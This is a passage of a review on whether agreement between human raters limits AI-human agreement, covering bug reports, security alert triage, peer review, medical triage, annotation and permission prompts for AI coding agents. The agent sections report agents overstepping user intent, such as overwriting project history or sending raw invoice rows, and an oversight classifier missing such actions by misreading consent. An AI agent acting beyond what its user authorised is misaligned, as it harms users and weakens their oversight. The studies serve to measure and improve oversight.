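Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015), in *On the unreliability of bug severity data*, examined groups of bug reports marked as duplicates in three open-source projects, OpenOffice, Mozilla and Eclipse. The severity labels were inconsistent in about 51% of the groups. Tian and colleagues also read the reports in a sample of 437 groups and found that in 95% of these groups all the reports described the same problem, so mistaken matches can't explain most of the inconsistency.

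The 51% figure is the share of groups with inconsistent labels, not the share of pairs of reporters who disagree. Groups in the sample averaged 3.2 reports, and one differing label makes a whole group inconsistent. In a group of three reports, two of the three pairs disagree if one label differs from the other two, and all three pairs disagree if all the labels differ. If every group had three reports, 51% inconsistent groups would mean that between 34% and 51% of pairs disagreed.

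Some of these disagreements may not be errors. The same bug might crash one person's program and only slow down another's, so each could choose a different label that fits what they saw. But developers still have to decide how soon to fix the bug. Of 21 developers who answered a survey by Tian and colleagues, 16 said they considered the severity label always or most of the time, and about two thirds used it to decide which bugs to work on first. More than 90% of reporters' labels never change.

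### Scoring predictors against unreliable labels

Researchers had already built programs to predict severity from the text of a bug report, and they scored each prediction against the recorded label. This method treats every recorded label as correct. If two of three reporters would call a bug "major" but the third filed the report and called it "critical", a prediction of "major" counts as wrong.

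Tian and colleagues instead treat the program as one more rater. They measure how well people agree with each other on duplicate reports and how well the program agrees with people. They report 77% to 86% agreement between existing programs and human labels under this method, and conclude that the programs perform well.

This is a fairer test than assuming the recorded labels are correct, because it lets us compare the program's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. But it doesn't measure accuracy. If reporters generally underrate security bugs, as the first reporters of Firefox flaws seem to have done, a program can agree with them closely by underrating the same bugs.

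Tian and colleagues also argue that if people can't agree on a bug's severity, we shouldn't expect a program to do any better. This wrongly treats human-human agreement as a ceiling, which a program could exceed by combining the labels of many similar reports. The argument is closer to the truth for one of the programs they tested, which copies the label a person gave to the most similar earlier report. Even if that program always found a report of the same bug, it would match a reporter only about as often as two reporters match each other.

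### Closing or escalating an alert

The largest experiment on alerts shows how analysts investigate but not how often they agree. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (2025), Kersten, Beelen and colleagues observed five junior analysts at a commercial security operations center, all interns with about three months' experience. The analysts thought aloud while deciding whether to escalate or dismiss alerts. The researchers gave each of 200 alerts, 22 of them from simulated attacks, to two analysts, for a total of 400 investigations.

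The analysts looked for different information, in different orders. One usually began an attack investigation by checking which rule had triggered the alert. Another switched eight times in one case between searching the logs and checking whether an internet address was malicious. Analysts looked at information about the affected computer or its activity in 97% of investigations, but at related alerts in only 48%. They sometimes relied on memory instead, recognizing a type of alert that was usually harmless.

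Two analysts can follow different steps and still make the same decision. Kersten and colleagues had two decisions on each of the 200 alerts, but they don't report how often the two matched. The 88% agreement in their paper is between the researchers who coded the recordings.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate agreement. Twelve full-time analysts at a European security operations center (SOC) had 30 minutes to decide whether each of six real cases from their own network was a true or false alarm and explain why.

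| Case | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan by the company's own security scanner | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Permitted traffic from developers | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Windows connection check | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Unstable Wi-Fi connection | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Malicious script in quarantine | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. Excluding the three missing answers, any two analysts agreed on a case 77% of the time, and kappa was about 0.5. A system that gave each case its most common answer would have matched a randomly chosen analyst 87% of the time. So in this small example, too, agreement between analysts understates the ceiling on AI-human agreement.

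Even this study has an uncertain reference label. Its main text classifies the Windows connection check as a false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true alarm. If the footnote is right, the analysts were correct only 75% of the time, though their agreement with each other would not change.

Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. Eleven analysts recognized the developers' traffic as harmless, but only one could say why. Some said it felt normal. They may have had useful knowledge that they couldn't put into words under time pressure, or they may have guessed, and six cases are too few to tell which.

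One analyst explained that the action "was prevented, it is OK". This is dangerous as a general rule, because a computer that tries to contact an attacker's server may be infected even if a firewall blocks the attempt. If the analyst applied the rule consistently, it would be an idiosyncrasy, and a system that imitates analysts' past actions, like one described in *CORTEX* (2025), could learn to close such alerts too.

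### How thin the evidence is

Moosmann and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which four analysts each judged the same ten alerts and each made one mistake. Two analysts agreed on 80% to 90% of the alerts, depending on which ones they got wrong. Together, the two experiments cover 16 analysts and 16 cases, while the meta-analysis of the Emergency Severity Index alone pooled 19 studies of agreement.

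The two experiments are too small to give a reliable agreement rate for escalation, let alone a ceiling for AI systems. No analyst judged the same alert twice in either experiment, so the results can't separate lasting differences between analysts from occasion noise. Analysts also decided whether an alarm was genuine, which isn't quite the same as deciding whether to escalate it. There is even less evidence on agreement about the severity of live incidents, because the CVSS and bug-report studies concern software flaws, not attacks in progress.

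Interviews provide some further evidence of disagreement but don't measure how often it occurs. *REFINE* (2026) cites a 2019 interview study by Kokulu and colleagues that found disagreements between the managers of security operations centers and their analysts. *REFINE* also warns that triage criteria change over time, so an analyst's decision from last year may no longer be a suitable reference label.

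Researchers can also score AI systems against known attacks instead of analysts' decisions. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity and tested AI agents on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a staged attack. Agents organized in five common ways missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Tsegai and colleagues also designed a system in which one agent challenges another's conclusion and a third decides. It missed 3.1%.

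This avoids analysts' shared mistakes, but someone still has to decide which alerts deserve escalation. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an attacker scanning a website for hidden pages or weaknesses. The rules at the center that Kersten and colleagues studied require analysts to dismiss failed attacks on internet-facing systems. An analyst there might correctly close many of the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues' agents had to escalate.

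## Duplicated approval decisions and permission prompts for AI agents

Approval records, like moderation logs, usually contain only one person's decision on each case. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, obtained two decisions on about a tenth of the submitted papers by sending them to two independent committees. Accepting a paper is a slower decision than letting an AI agent delete a file, but organizations rarely duplicate approval decisions on this scale.

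### Papers judged by two committees

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The kappas below are calculated from the counts in these papers.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
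| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The 580 joint rejections include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers, and kappa was 0.31.

In 2021, two committees reviewed the same papers and agreed on 77.0% of them. A program that rejected every paper would have agreed with one of the committees on 77.3%, because most papers are rejected.

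Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. The area chairs, who led the review of each paper, could mark an acceptance as one that might move down or a rejection as one that might move up. If such near misses count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed the chairs of disputed papers the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. The chair said the paper could have gone either way in 48% of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%.

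Other disputes arose because one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. More careful reading could settle these disputes, but it wouldn't help much with a paper that could reasonably be accepted or rejected.

The committees agreed least when they picked a few papers from many. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. They flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethics review, an escalation decision, and again had only 3 in common. If those counts cover all 882 papers, raw agreement on the ethics flags was 96% and kappa was 0.11.

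Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of the 2014 reviewers' scores into three parts: 1.28 for the view of a paper that reviewers shared, a much smaller 0.24 for level differences (how strict each reviewer was overall), and 1.27 for each reviewer's own opinion of the particular paper. The last part includes both pattern differences and occasion noise, which can't be separated because no reviewer scored a paper twice. The model may overstate how much reviewers had in common, because it predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between the average scores of two three-reviewer committees, but the measured correlation was 0.55.

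Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with the papers' citations seven years later. They found a correlation among the rejected papers they could trace, but none among the accepted papers. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

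AI agents run commands, edit files and send messages, and many ask the user for permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but the rate alone can't show that, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a careful user would approve those too. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants a different approach. The 97% also covers only the prompts that users saw. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

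An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a classifier that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

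| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The drop looks like fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

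The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may have been less careful than people are with their own files. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The experiment also didn't count the harmless commands that the classifier blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

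An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, does give a false alarm rate for the version of the classifier it describes, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier on high-stakes infrastructure.

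There is also some evidence from real projects. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have given the agent different kinds of work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default.

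### Scoring a system against an inattentive operator

Suppose a developer scores a system against a log in which the operator approved 97% of requests. A system that approves every request agrees with the log 97% of the time. Chance agreement is also 97%, so kappa is 0, as it was for the analyst who closed every alert without reviewing it.

Kappa can be used to identify a system that approves everything, but not an inattentive operator. For example, an operator might receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, and refuse 30. Only 3 of the refused requests are dangerous, and the other 27 are harmless actions the operator didn't want for some other reason.

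| System | Agreement with the operator | Kappa | Dangerous actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 97.0% | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| Copies the operator exactly | 100% | 1 | 3 of 20 |
| Blocks only the dangerous actions | 95.6% | 0.10 | 20 of 20 |

The system with the best safety record has the lowest raw agreement and a kappa close to zero, while the system with a perfect kappa lets 17 dangerous actions through. High agreement with an inattentive operator is therefore not evidence of good judgment, whichever statistic the developer uses.

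The same thing happens with the real counts from Anthropic's experiment. The classifier and the testers agreed on 247 of the 1,053 commands (23%), with a kappa of 0.02. A system that approved everything would have been wrong every time, yet it would have agreed with the testers 86% of the time. We can see that the classifier did better only if we have an independent judgment of which commands are dangerous.

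### What the operator can see

Users approve some bad actions because they lack information, not because they aren't paying attention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent had copied the raw invoice rows into that file several steps earlier. A user who sees only the last request cannot know this.

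Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

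Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step only reorganized those facts and may have made no difference, since each interface had just 20 people and the uncertainty interval includes zero. Approvals used as reference labels to train or score a system therefore depend on the permission prompt. A log collected with short descriptions would contain approvals of many unsafe actions even if every user had read every word.

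Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that approvals also depend on how the permission system works. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on every action as it came up approved 40% of these seven. Others first set standing rules, and mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. When it asked about one of the seven, they approved it 67% of the time. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because people who had set a rule of "never" for an action weren't asked about it. But the second group's approval rate was higher for each of the seven actions.

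### How much autonomy users grant

Users differ in how many of an agent's actions they want to approve. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

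Anthropic interprets this as users switching from checking each step to watching for trouble. That may be right, though people who trusted the agent from the beginning may also have been more likely to reach 750 sessions. Either way, an approval log leaves out much of experienced users' judgment, because they refuse actions by interrupting the agent rather than by answering prompts.

One person's approvals can also vary with the circumstances. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on the risk of the action, but also on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and how much time they had, so a developer in a hurry might approve a command they would otherwise question. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than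 a stable preference. This is a problem for systems that predict a user's permission choices from past ones, such as the one in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025). They also note that a user who refuses may be rejecting only the command or the whole approach, and a log with only a yes or no doesn't distinguish the two.

### Agreement between people on agent actions

Several studies had people independently judge the same agent actions. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave three computer science students 156 written scenarios and asked whether the agent in each should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators judged whether each action was safe. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labeled the outputs of phone-use agents as safe, unsafe or failed. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation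 Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, had three annotators mark the points where someone should interrupt a coding agent. Yan's study provides two more figures, one from annotators who classified tools and one calculated from the published approval counts.

| Question | Study | Raters | Cases | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can this tool do, and what does it affect? | Yan | 3 | 120 | 0.88 to 0.89 |
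| Was the output safe, unsafe or failed? | *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | 2 | 198 | 0.69 to 0.85 (95% interval) |
| Was the action safe? | *AURA-Eval* | 3 per case | 84 | 0.76 |
| Should the agent act without asking? | Pochampally | 3 | 156 | 0.54 |
| Do you allow this action beyond the task? | Yan | 34 | 7 | 0.14 |
| Should someone interrupt the agent here? | Modgil | 3 | 56 | 0.05 |

People seem to agree more about what an action does than about whether an agent should be free to do it. The comparison is rough because the studies used different statistics, raters and cases. Modgil's cases all came from a single run of one agent, and the three annotators flagged only 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions. Their raw agreement was 73%, but they never all flagged the same action. All the raters in the table judged written, simulated or recorded actions, so none of these figures measures how often two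 people would agree on a request in their own work.

High raw agreement can also be hard to interpret. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators rated the risk of an agent's tool use from 0 to 3 and gave the same rating 91.5% of the time. Without the full counts, we can't tell how much of that agreement comes from harmless cases that everyone rated 0. Counting ratings one level apart as agreement raised the figure only to 91.7%, so when annotators disagreed, they were nearly always at least two levels apart.

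The decisions on Yan's seven actions show what the limit on AI-human agreement might be for contentious requests. Among the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it read private messages and 7 let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Two of these people chosen at random would agree on an average of 59% of the actions. A system that gave the most common answer for each action would match a random person 71% of the time. Judged by the assigned task, the correct answer was to refuse all seven, but a system that did so would match a random person only 60% of the time.

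The 59% applies only to actions that went beyond the task. The same people approved 94% of the actions the task required, so over the whole simulated day two of them would agree at least 77% of the time.

Pochampally's annotators also often allowed actions that nobody had requested. In 12 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the user had asked for the action, the share of votes for letting the agent act fell from 81% when the user had asked to 53% when the user had not. The majority still let the agent act in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases.

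Pochampally also wrote a simple rule that decides by looking for certain words, such as ones that suggest risk. It agreed with the annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten AI models tested. But across 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in an important feature, such as whether the user could undo a deletion, the rule changed its decision in only 9. Like a system that approves everything, though less obviously, the rule can agree with people without responding to what matters. Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios, to demonstrate this.

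Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three language-model personas rate the riskiness of 125 agent actions. One persona was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, close to the 0.54 among Pochampally's students, but it partly reflects how differently Turan set up the personas, so it doesn't estimate how often people agree.

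## Direct comparisons of AI-human and human-human agreement

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven language models the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital and compared the models' triage levels with the physicians'. The best model, DeepSeek, had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.467. But each patient had only one official rating, so nobody knows how often two of those physicians would have agreed, which is needed to interpret the model's score.

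A fair comparison needs AI-human and human-human agreement measured on the same cases, so figures from other hospitals can't replace the missing human-human figure. DeepSeek would look about as good as the staff if compared with nurses and physicians in Tabriz, who had a quadratic kappa of 0.482, but much worse if compared with the paramedics in Malaysia, who had 0.89. Few studies report both kinds of agreement on the same cases. AI-human agreement is higher than human-human agreement in some of them and lower in others. The Greek results are also dated, because the models are from 2025.

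### Political texts labeled by three people and 13 models

The most detailed comparison comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 14 published studies that had classified texts, for example by whether they contained moral rhetoric. For each study, they drew 100 texts and wrote a codebook, a set of labeling instructions with a yes-or-no question. The three researchers, all PhD students, labeled every text separately, without training or discussion. Thirteen language models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, labeled the same texts using the same codebooks.

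To see where the disagreements fell, Nakamura and colleagues held out one of the three raters at a time. They counted a text as clear if the other two gave it the same label and as ambiguous if they didn't. They then measured how often each model matched the held-out rater and averaged the results across the three raters. The human percentages below follow from the agreement rates reported for each study.

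| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and the people (all but the oldest model) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Clear texts: a model matches the held-out person | 89% | 81% |
| Clear texts: another person matches the held-out person | 92% | 81% |
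| Ambiguous texts: a model matches the held-out person | 66% | 65% |
| Ambiguous texts: another person matches the held-out person | 50% | 50% |

The last row is always 50% because, with two possible labels, the held-out person must agree with exactly one of two people who disagree. In the first group of studies, the models did slightly worse than a person on clear texts and better on ambiguous ones, and the two differences roughly cancelled out.

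Three people per text are too few to tell how people in general would divide on these texts, so it's hard to say whether 66% is a good score. If people typically divide two to one, the models are scoring almost as high as they can, but if people divide four to one, the models are making many avoidable mistakes.

The models also disagreed with each other more on the texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that answered yes. The measure is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the first group of studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three people were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they weren't. For comparison, an 11-to-2 split among the models gives 0.26. A team could therefore run several models on unlabeled texts and send the ones they disagree on to human reviewers.

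Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguous texts or instructions rather than model errors. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if some texts had one correct answer that takes careful reading to find. Hurried people would disagree with each other about such texts, and so would weak models.

An experiment with one of the codebooks further supports the ambiguity explanation. The researchers rewrote the instructions for a study of political debates about foreign adversaries, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the three human raters rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the human raters. Two small, older models got worse, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions. The human raters had seen the texts before and had developed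 the new rules themselves, so practice may explain some of their improvement, though it can't explain the models' improvement.

The human side of the comparison is fairly weak. Trained coders who had practiced together would probably have agreed more, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge, and the models might then have fallen short. One of the 13 models, GPT-5.5, had also helped write the codebooks. But 165 paid online workers labeled some of the same texts, and they agreed with the three researchers less than the models did. How well a model compares with people therefore depends partly on which people are chosen.

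### Moderators and nurses

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with human moderators on 1,306 Bluesky posts. Bluesky's moderation service had labeled 520 as rude, and the other 786 were random posts without a label. Two of the researchers judged every post by the service's one-sentence definition of rudeness. The service and the two researchers agreed with each other on 83% to 92% of posts, depending on the pair. The models agreed with the service on 84% to 91%, which is within the human range.

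Some of that agreement came from a safety filter rather than the models. The cloud provider's filter blocked about a tenth of the posts sent to GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok 4, and Chou and colleagues counted each blocked post as a "rude" verdict. They also only inferred that people made the service's decisions, because more than 80% of the labels appeared at least a day after the post. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study is a poor guide to what current models can do.

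In a children's emergency department in Istanbul, GPT-4o agreed with physicians more than nurses did, while Grok 3 agreed with them less. Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026), in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, collected ratings of 1,505 children on the Emergency Severity Index. A nurse rated each child on arrival, and a pediatric specialist who didn't know the nurse's rating gave a second one within about half an hour. The AI systems saw only a short written summary of each child's age, sex, complaint, chronic illnesses and vital signs. Kappa with the physicians was 0.69 for GPT-4o, 0.42 for the nurses and 0.31 for Grok 3.

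The published table of counts gives the nurses an unweighted kappa of about 0.35 instead of 0.42, but this doesn't change the order. More importantly, no two physicians rated the same child, so although GPT-4o agreed with the physicians more than these nurses did, it may have agreed with them less than a second physician would have. These nurses also had an unusually low kappa. In the meta-analysis by Pishbin and colleagues, agreement between nurses and physicians averaged 0.756, which is higher than GPT-4o's figure. Both models are now old, and the version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024.

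### Comparing a system with an average and people with each other

An AI system can appear to outperform people because it is compared with the raters' average, which is easier to match than a single rater's score. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), at least three people rated the quality of each of 1,200 figures from computer science papers on a scale from 1 to 10. The best AI system came within one point of the raters' average on 93.4% of figures, while two raters came within one point of each other on 71.5%.

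The system's large apparent lead may partly reflect the comparison with an average, which contains less random error than one person's rating. Most figures were also good, so their averages were close together. Someone who gave every figure a score of 8.13 without looking at it would have come within one point of the average 87.9% of the time. Deng and colleagues note that the two rates measure different things, and they warn against reading the result as superhuman performance on the hardest part of the task, which was checking figures against their captions.

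Comparing each person with the average of the other raters is fairer, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. By that method, people were off by 0.70 points on average, the AI system by 0.42 and the constant guess by 0.57. The constant guess still has a smaller error than people because it has no random scatter, although it gives good and bad figures the same score. The system's scores do separate good figures from bad ones to some extent, with a rank correlation of 0.598 with the raters' averages.

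The same problem affects one result in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*. An AI judge and four annotators rated how well 168 computer-generated images matched a description, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Compared with | AI judge | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator (weighted kappa) | 0.53 to 0.58 | 0.53 on average |
| The majority of the four annotators (kappa) | 0.73 | no figure |
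| The annotators' average rating (correlation) | 0.70 | 0.59 to 0.66, leaving out the annotator's own rating |

The paper describes the judge's agreement of 0.73 as higher than the agreement between any two annotators. This compares the judge's agreement with a group of annotators to the agreement between two individuals. When the judge is also compared with single annotators, its lead shrinks to about 0.03.

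The correlations are a better test, though they still favor the judge slightly, because its scores were compared with an average of four people and each annotator's with an average of three. By the reasoning behind the square-root rule, a typical annotator would correlate at about 0.64 with an average of four, which is still below the judge's correlation. But the researchers chose images that covered the range of the judge's scores evenly, which gave those scores more spread than usual and probably raised the judge's correlations more than the annotators'. The judge seems to have been about as reliable as one more annotator, and the evidence that it was better is weak.

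### Systems below the human range

In other studies, people agreed with each other clearly more than AI systems agreed with them. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, had two researchers rate 280 papers from one to three stars for relevance to a review of how food systems change. Kappa between the two researchers was 0.310. In the published comparisons with AI models, kappa was −0.008 between one researcher and ChatGPT, and 0.172 between the other researcher and Claude.

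The researchers also agreed on a list of the 31 most relevant papers, and only six of them were among Claude's top 31. Two lists of 31 drawn at random from 280 papers would share between three and four on average. There is no human figure to compare this low overlap with, because the study doesn't report how many papers the researchers' lists would have shared if they had drawn them up separately.

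Part of the gap may come from the two researchers' shared understanding of relevance, which a prompt may not have conveyed to the models. The researchers worked on the same project and had discussed what makes a paper good. The models also used less of the scale than the researchers did, giving more papers similar ratings. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these results are dated too.

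Newer models have also agreed with experts less often than other experts do on a harder judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four raters, who discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and the reference label for each pair is one researcher's preference. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the label 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers matched it 77% of the time.

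The researchers reached 77% agreement only on selected pairs. At first, they agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% counting only preferences that a researcher expressed with strong confidence after the discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required that researcher's scores for the two proposals to differ by at least two points. The 77% therefore describes cases in which one researcher saw a clear difference, and researchers choosing between typical proposals would agree less. The comparison with the models is still reasonable because the models were tested on the same pairs.

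The human estimate is indirect. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who set the label. They counted the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one and left out ties. Another researcher had scored both proposals in 50 of the 92 pairs, and agreement on those was 83%. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points because there are so few pairs. The researchers probably did do better than the models, but it is unclear by how much.

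A system's agreement with the label can exceed 77%. If the researchers were equally accurate and made independent errors, a system that was always right would match the label about 87% of the time.

Fable 5 matched the label on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it matched the label on only about 4 of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A score that far below chance suggests that the model consistently applied a standard that the researchers didn't share. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, even though they had been instructed not to focus on that. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

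A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had made a serious effort. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might help both. Fable 5 scored 48% on its lowest effort setting and 60% on its highest, but no other model clearly improved with more reasoning.

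Almost all the other models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agent tasks. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap, because Fable 5 already did better on pairs with different research questions.

### Equal agreement with different errors

A system and a person may match the reference label equally often but make different mistakes. In the Istanbul study, the nurses matched the physicians' triage level for 53% of the children, and Grok 3 matched it for 47%. The physicians had put 129 children at level 2, the most urgent level they used.

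| | Nurses | Grok 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level as the physician | 53% | 47% | 76% |
| Urgent children recognized, out of 129 | 48 | 126 | 107 |
| Other children wrongly rated as urgent | 1 | 213 | 27 |

The nurses missed most of the urgent children but raised almost no false alarms, while Grok 3 caught most of the urgent children but raised many false alarms. Replacing the nurses' ratings with Grok 3's would change the agreement rate little, but doctors would have to see more than 200 extra children urgently. The nurses' misses also mattered, because 60 of the 64 children whom the hospital admitted were among the 129 whom the physicians had rated as urgent.

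Weighted kappa can also hide such differences. In the Greek triage study, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 had almost the same quadratic kappa (0.467 and 0.465), but DeepSeek matched the physician's triage level exactly for 59% of patients and Gemini 2.5 for only 44%. Gemini 2.5 was also more likely to rate patients as too urgent.

The balance between missed violations and false alarms matters even more in moderation, because most posts are harmless. On posts where all the human judgments agreed, Chou and colleagues found that the models caught 95% to 98% of the rude posts but also flagged 4% to 9% of the others. False alarms are a bigger problem among ordinary posts than in the test set, where 40% of posts came from the moderation service's list of rude ones. In a sample of 4.3 million ordinary posts, the service had labeled 26 as rude. The service misses some rude posts, but a model with the same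 false alarm rate would flag roughly 170,000 to 390,000 harmless posts in that sample.

Nakamura and colleagues partly address this problem by checking whether models and people disagree on the same texts. But a model could have difficulty with the same texts as people and still lean in one direction whenever it is uncertain. Researchers need to compare the direction of the errors as well as their number to detect this.

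The image-judging study shows that a small check can miss a judge's bias. The researchers wanted to know which kind of text most helps an image generator, so a judge that favored images from one kind would distort the answer. Their first check, on the 168 images, found no such bias, but it was too small to detect one of less than about 0.45 points on the two-point scale. They then had two annotators rate images for 40 new descriptions, with one image from each kind of text. The judge scored images based on a short reference description 0.38 points higher than images based on the generator's own reasoning. The annotators put the difference at 0.03, and the researchers withdrew their claim that the short description was better.

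## Repeated ratings by one person and statistical models of that person

When a system learns from one operator, agreement between different people is a poor guide to how well it has learned. Suppose a system trained on one nurse's triage levels matches that nurse on 75% of new patients, while two nurses in the department match each other on 60%. Whether 75% is good depends on the nurse's self-agreement, which is how often the nurse would give the same patient the same level twice. As with the assessors of software flaws, the ceiling on the system's agreement with the nurse lies between the nurse's self-agreement and its square root. If self-agreement is 95%, the system has missed much of what the nurse does consistently. If it's 60%, the ceiling is at most 77%, and the system has almost no room to improve.

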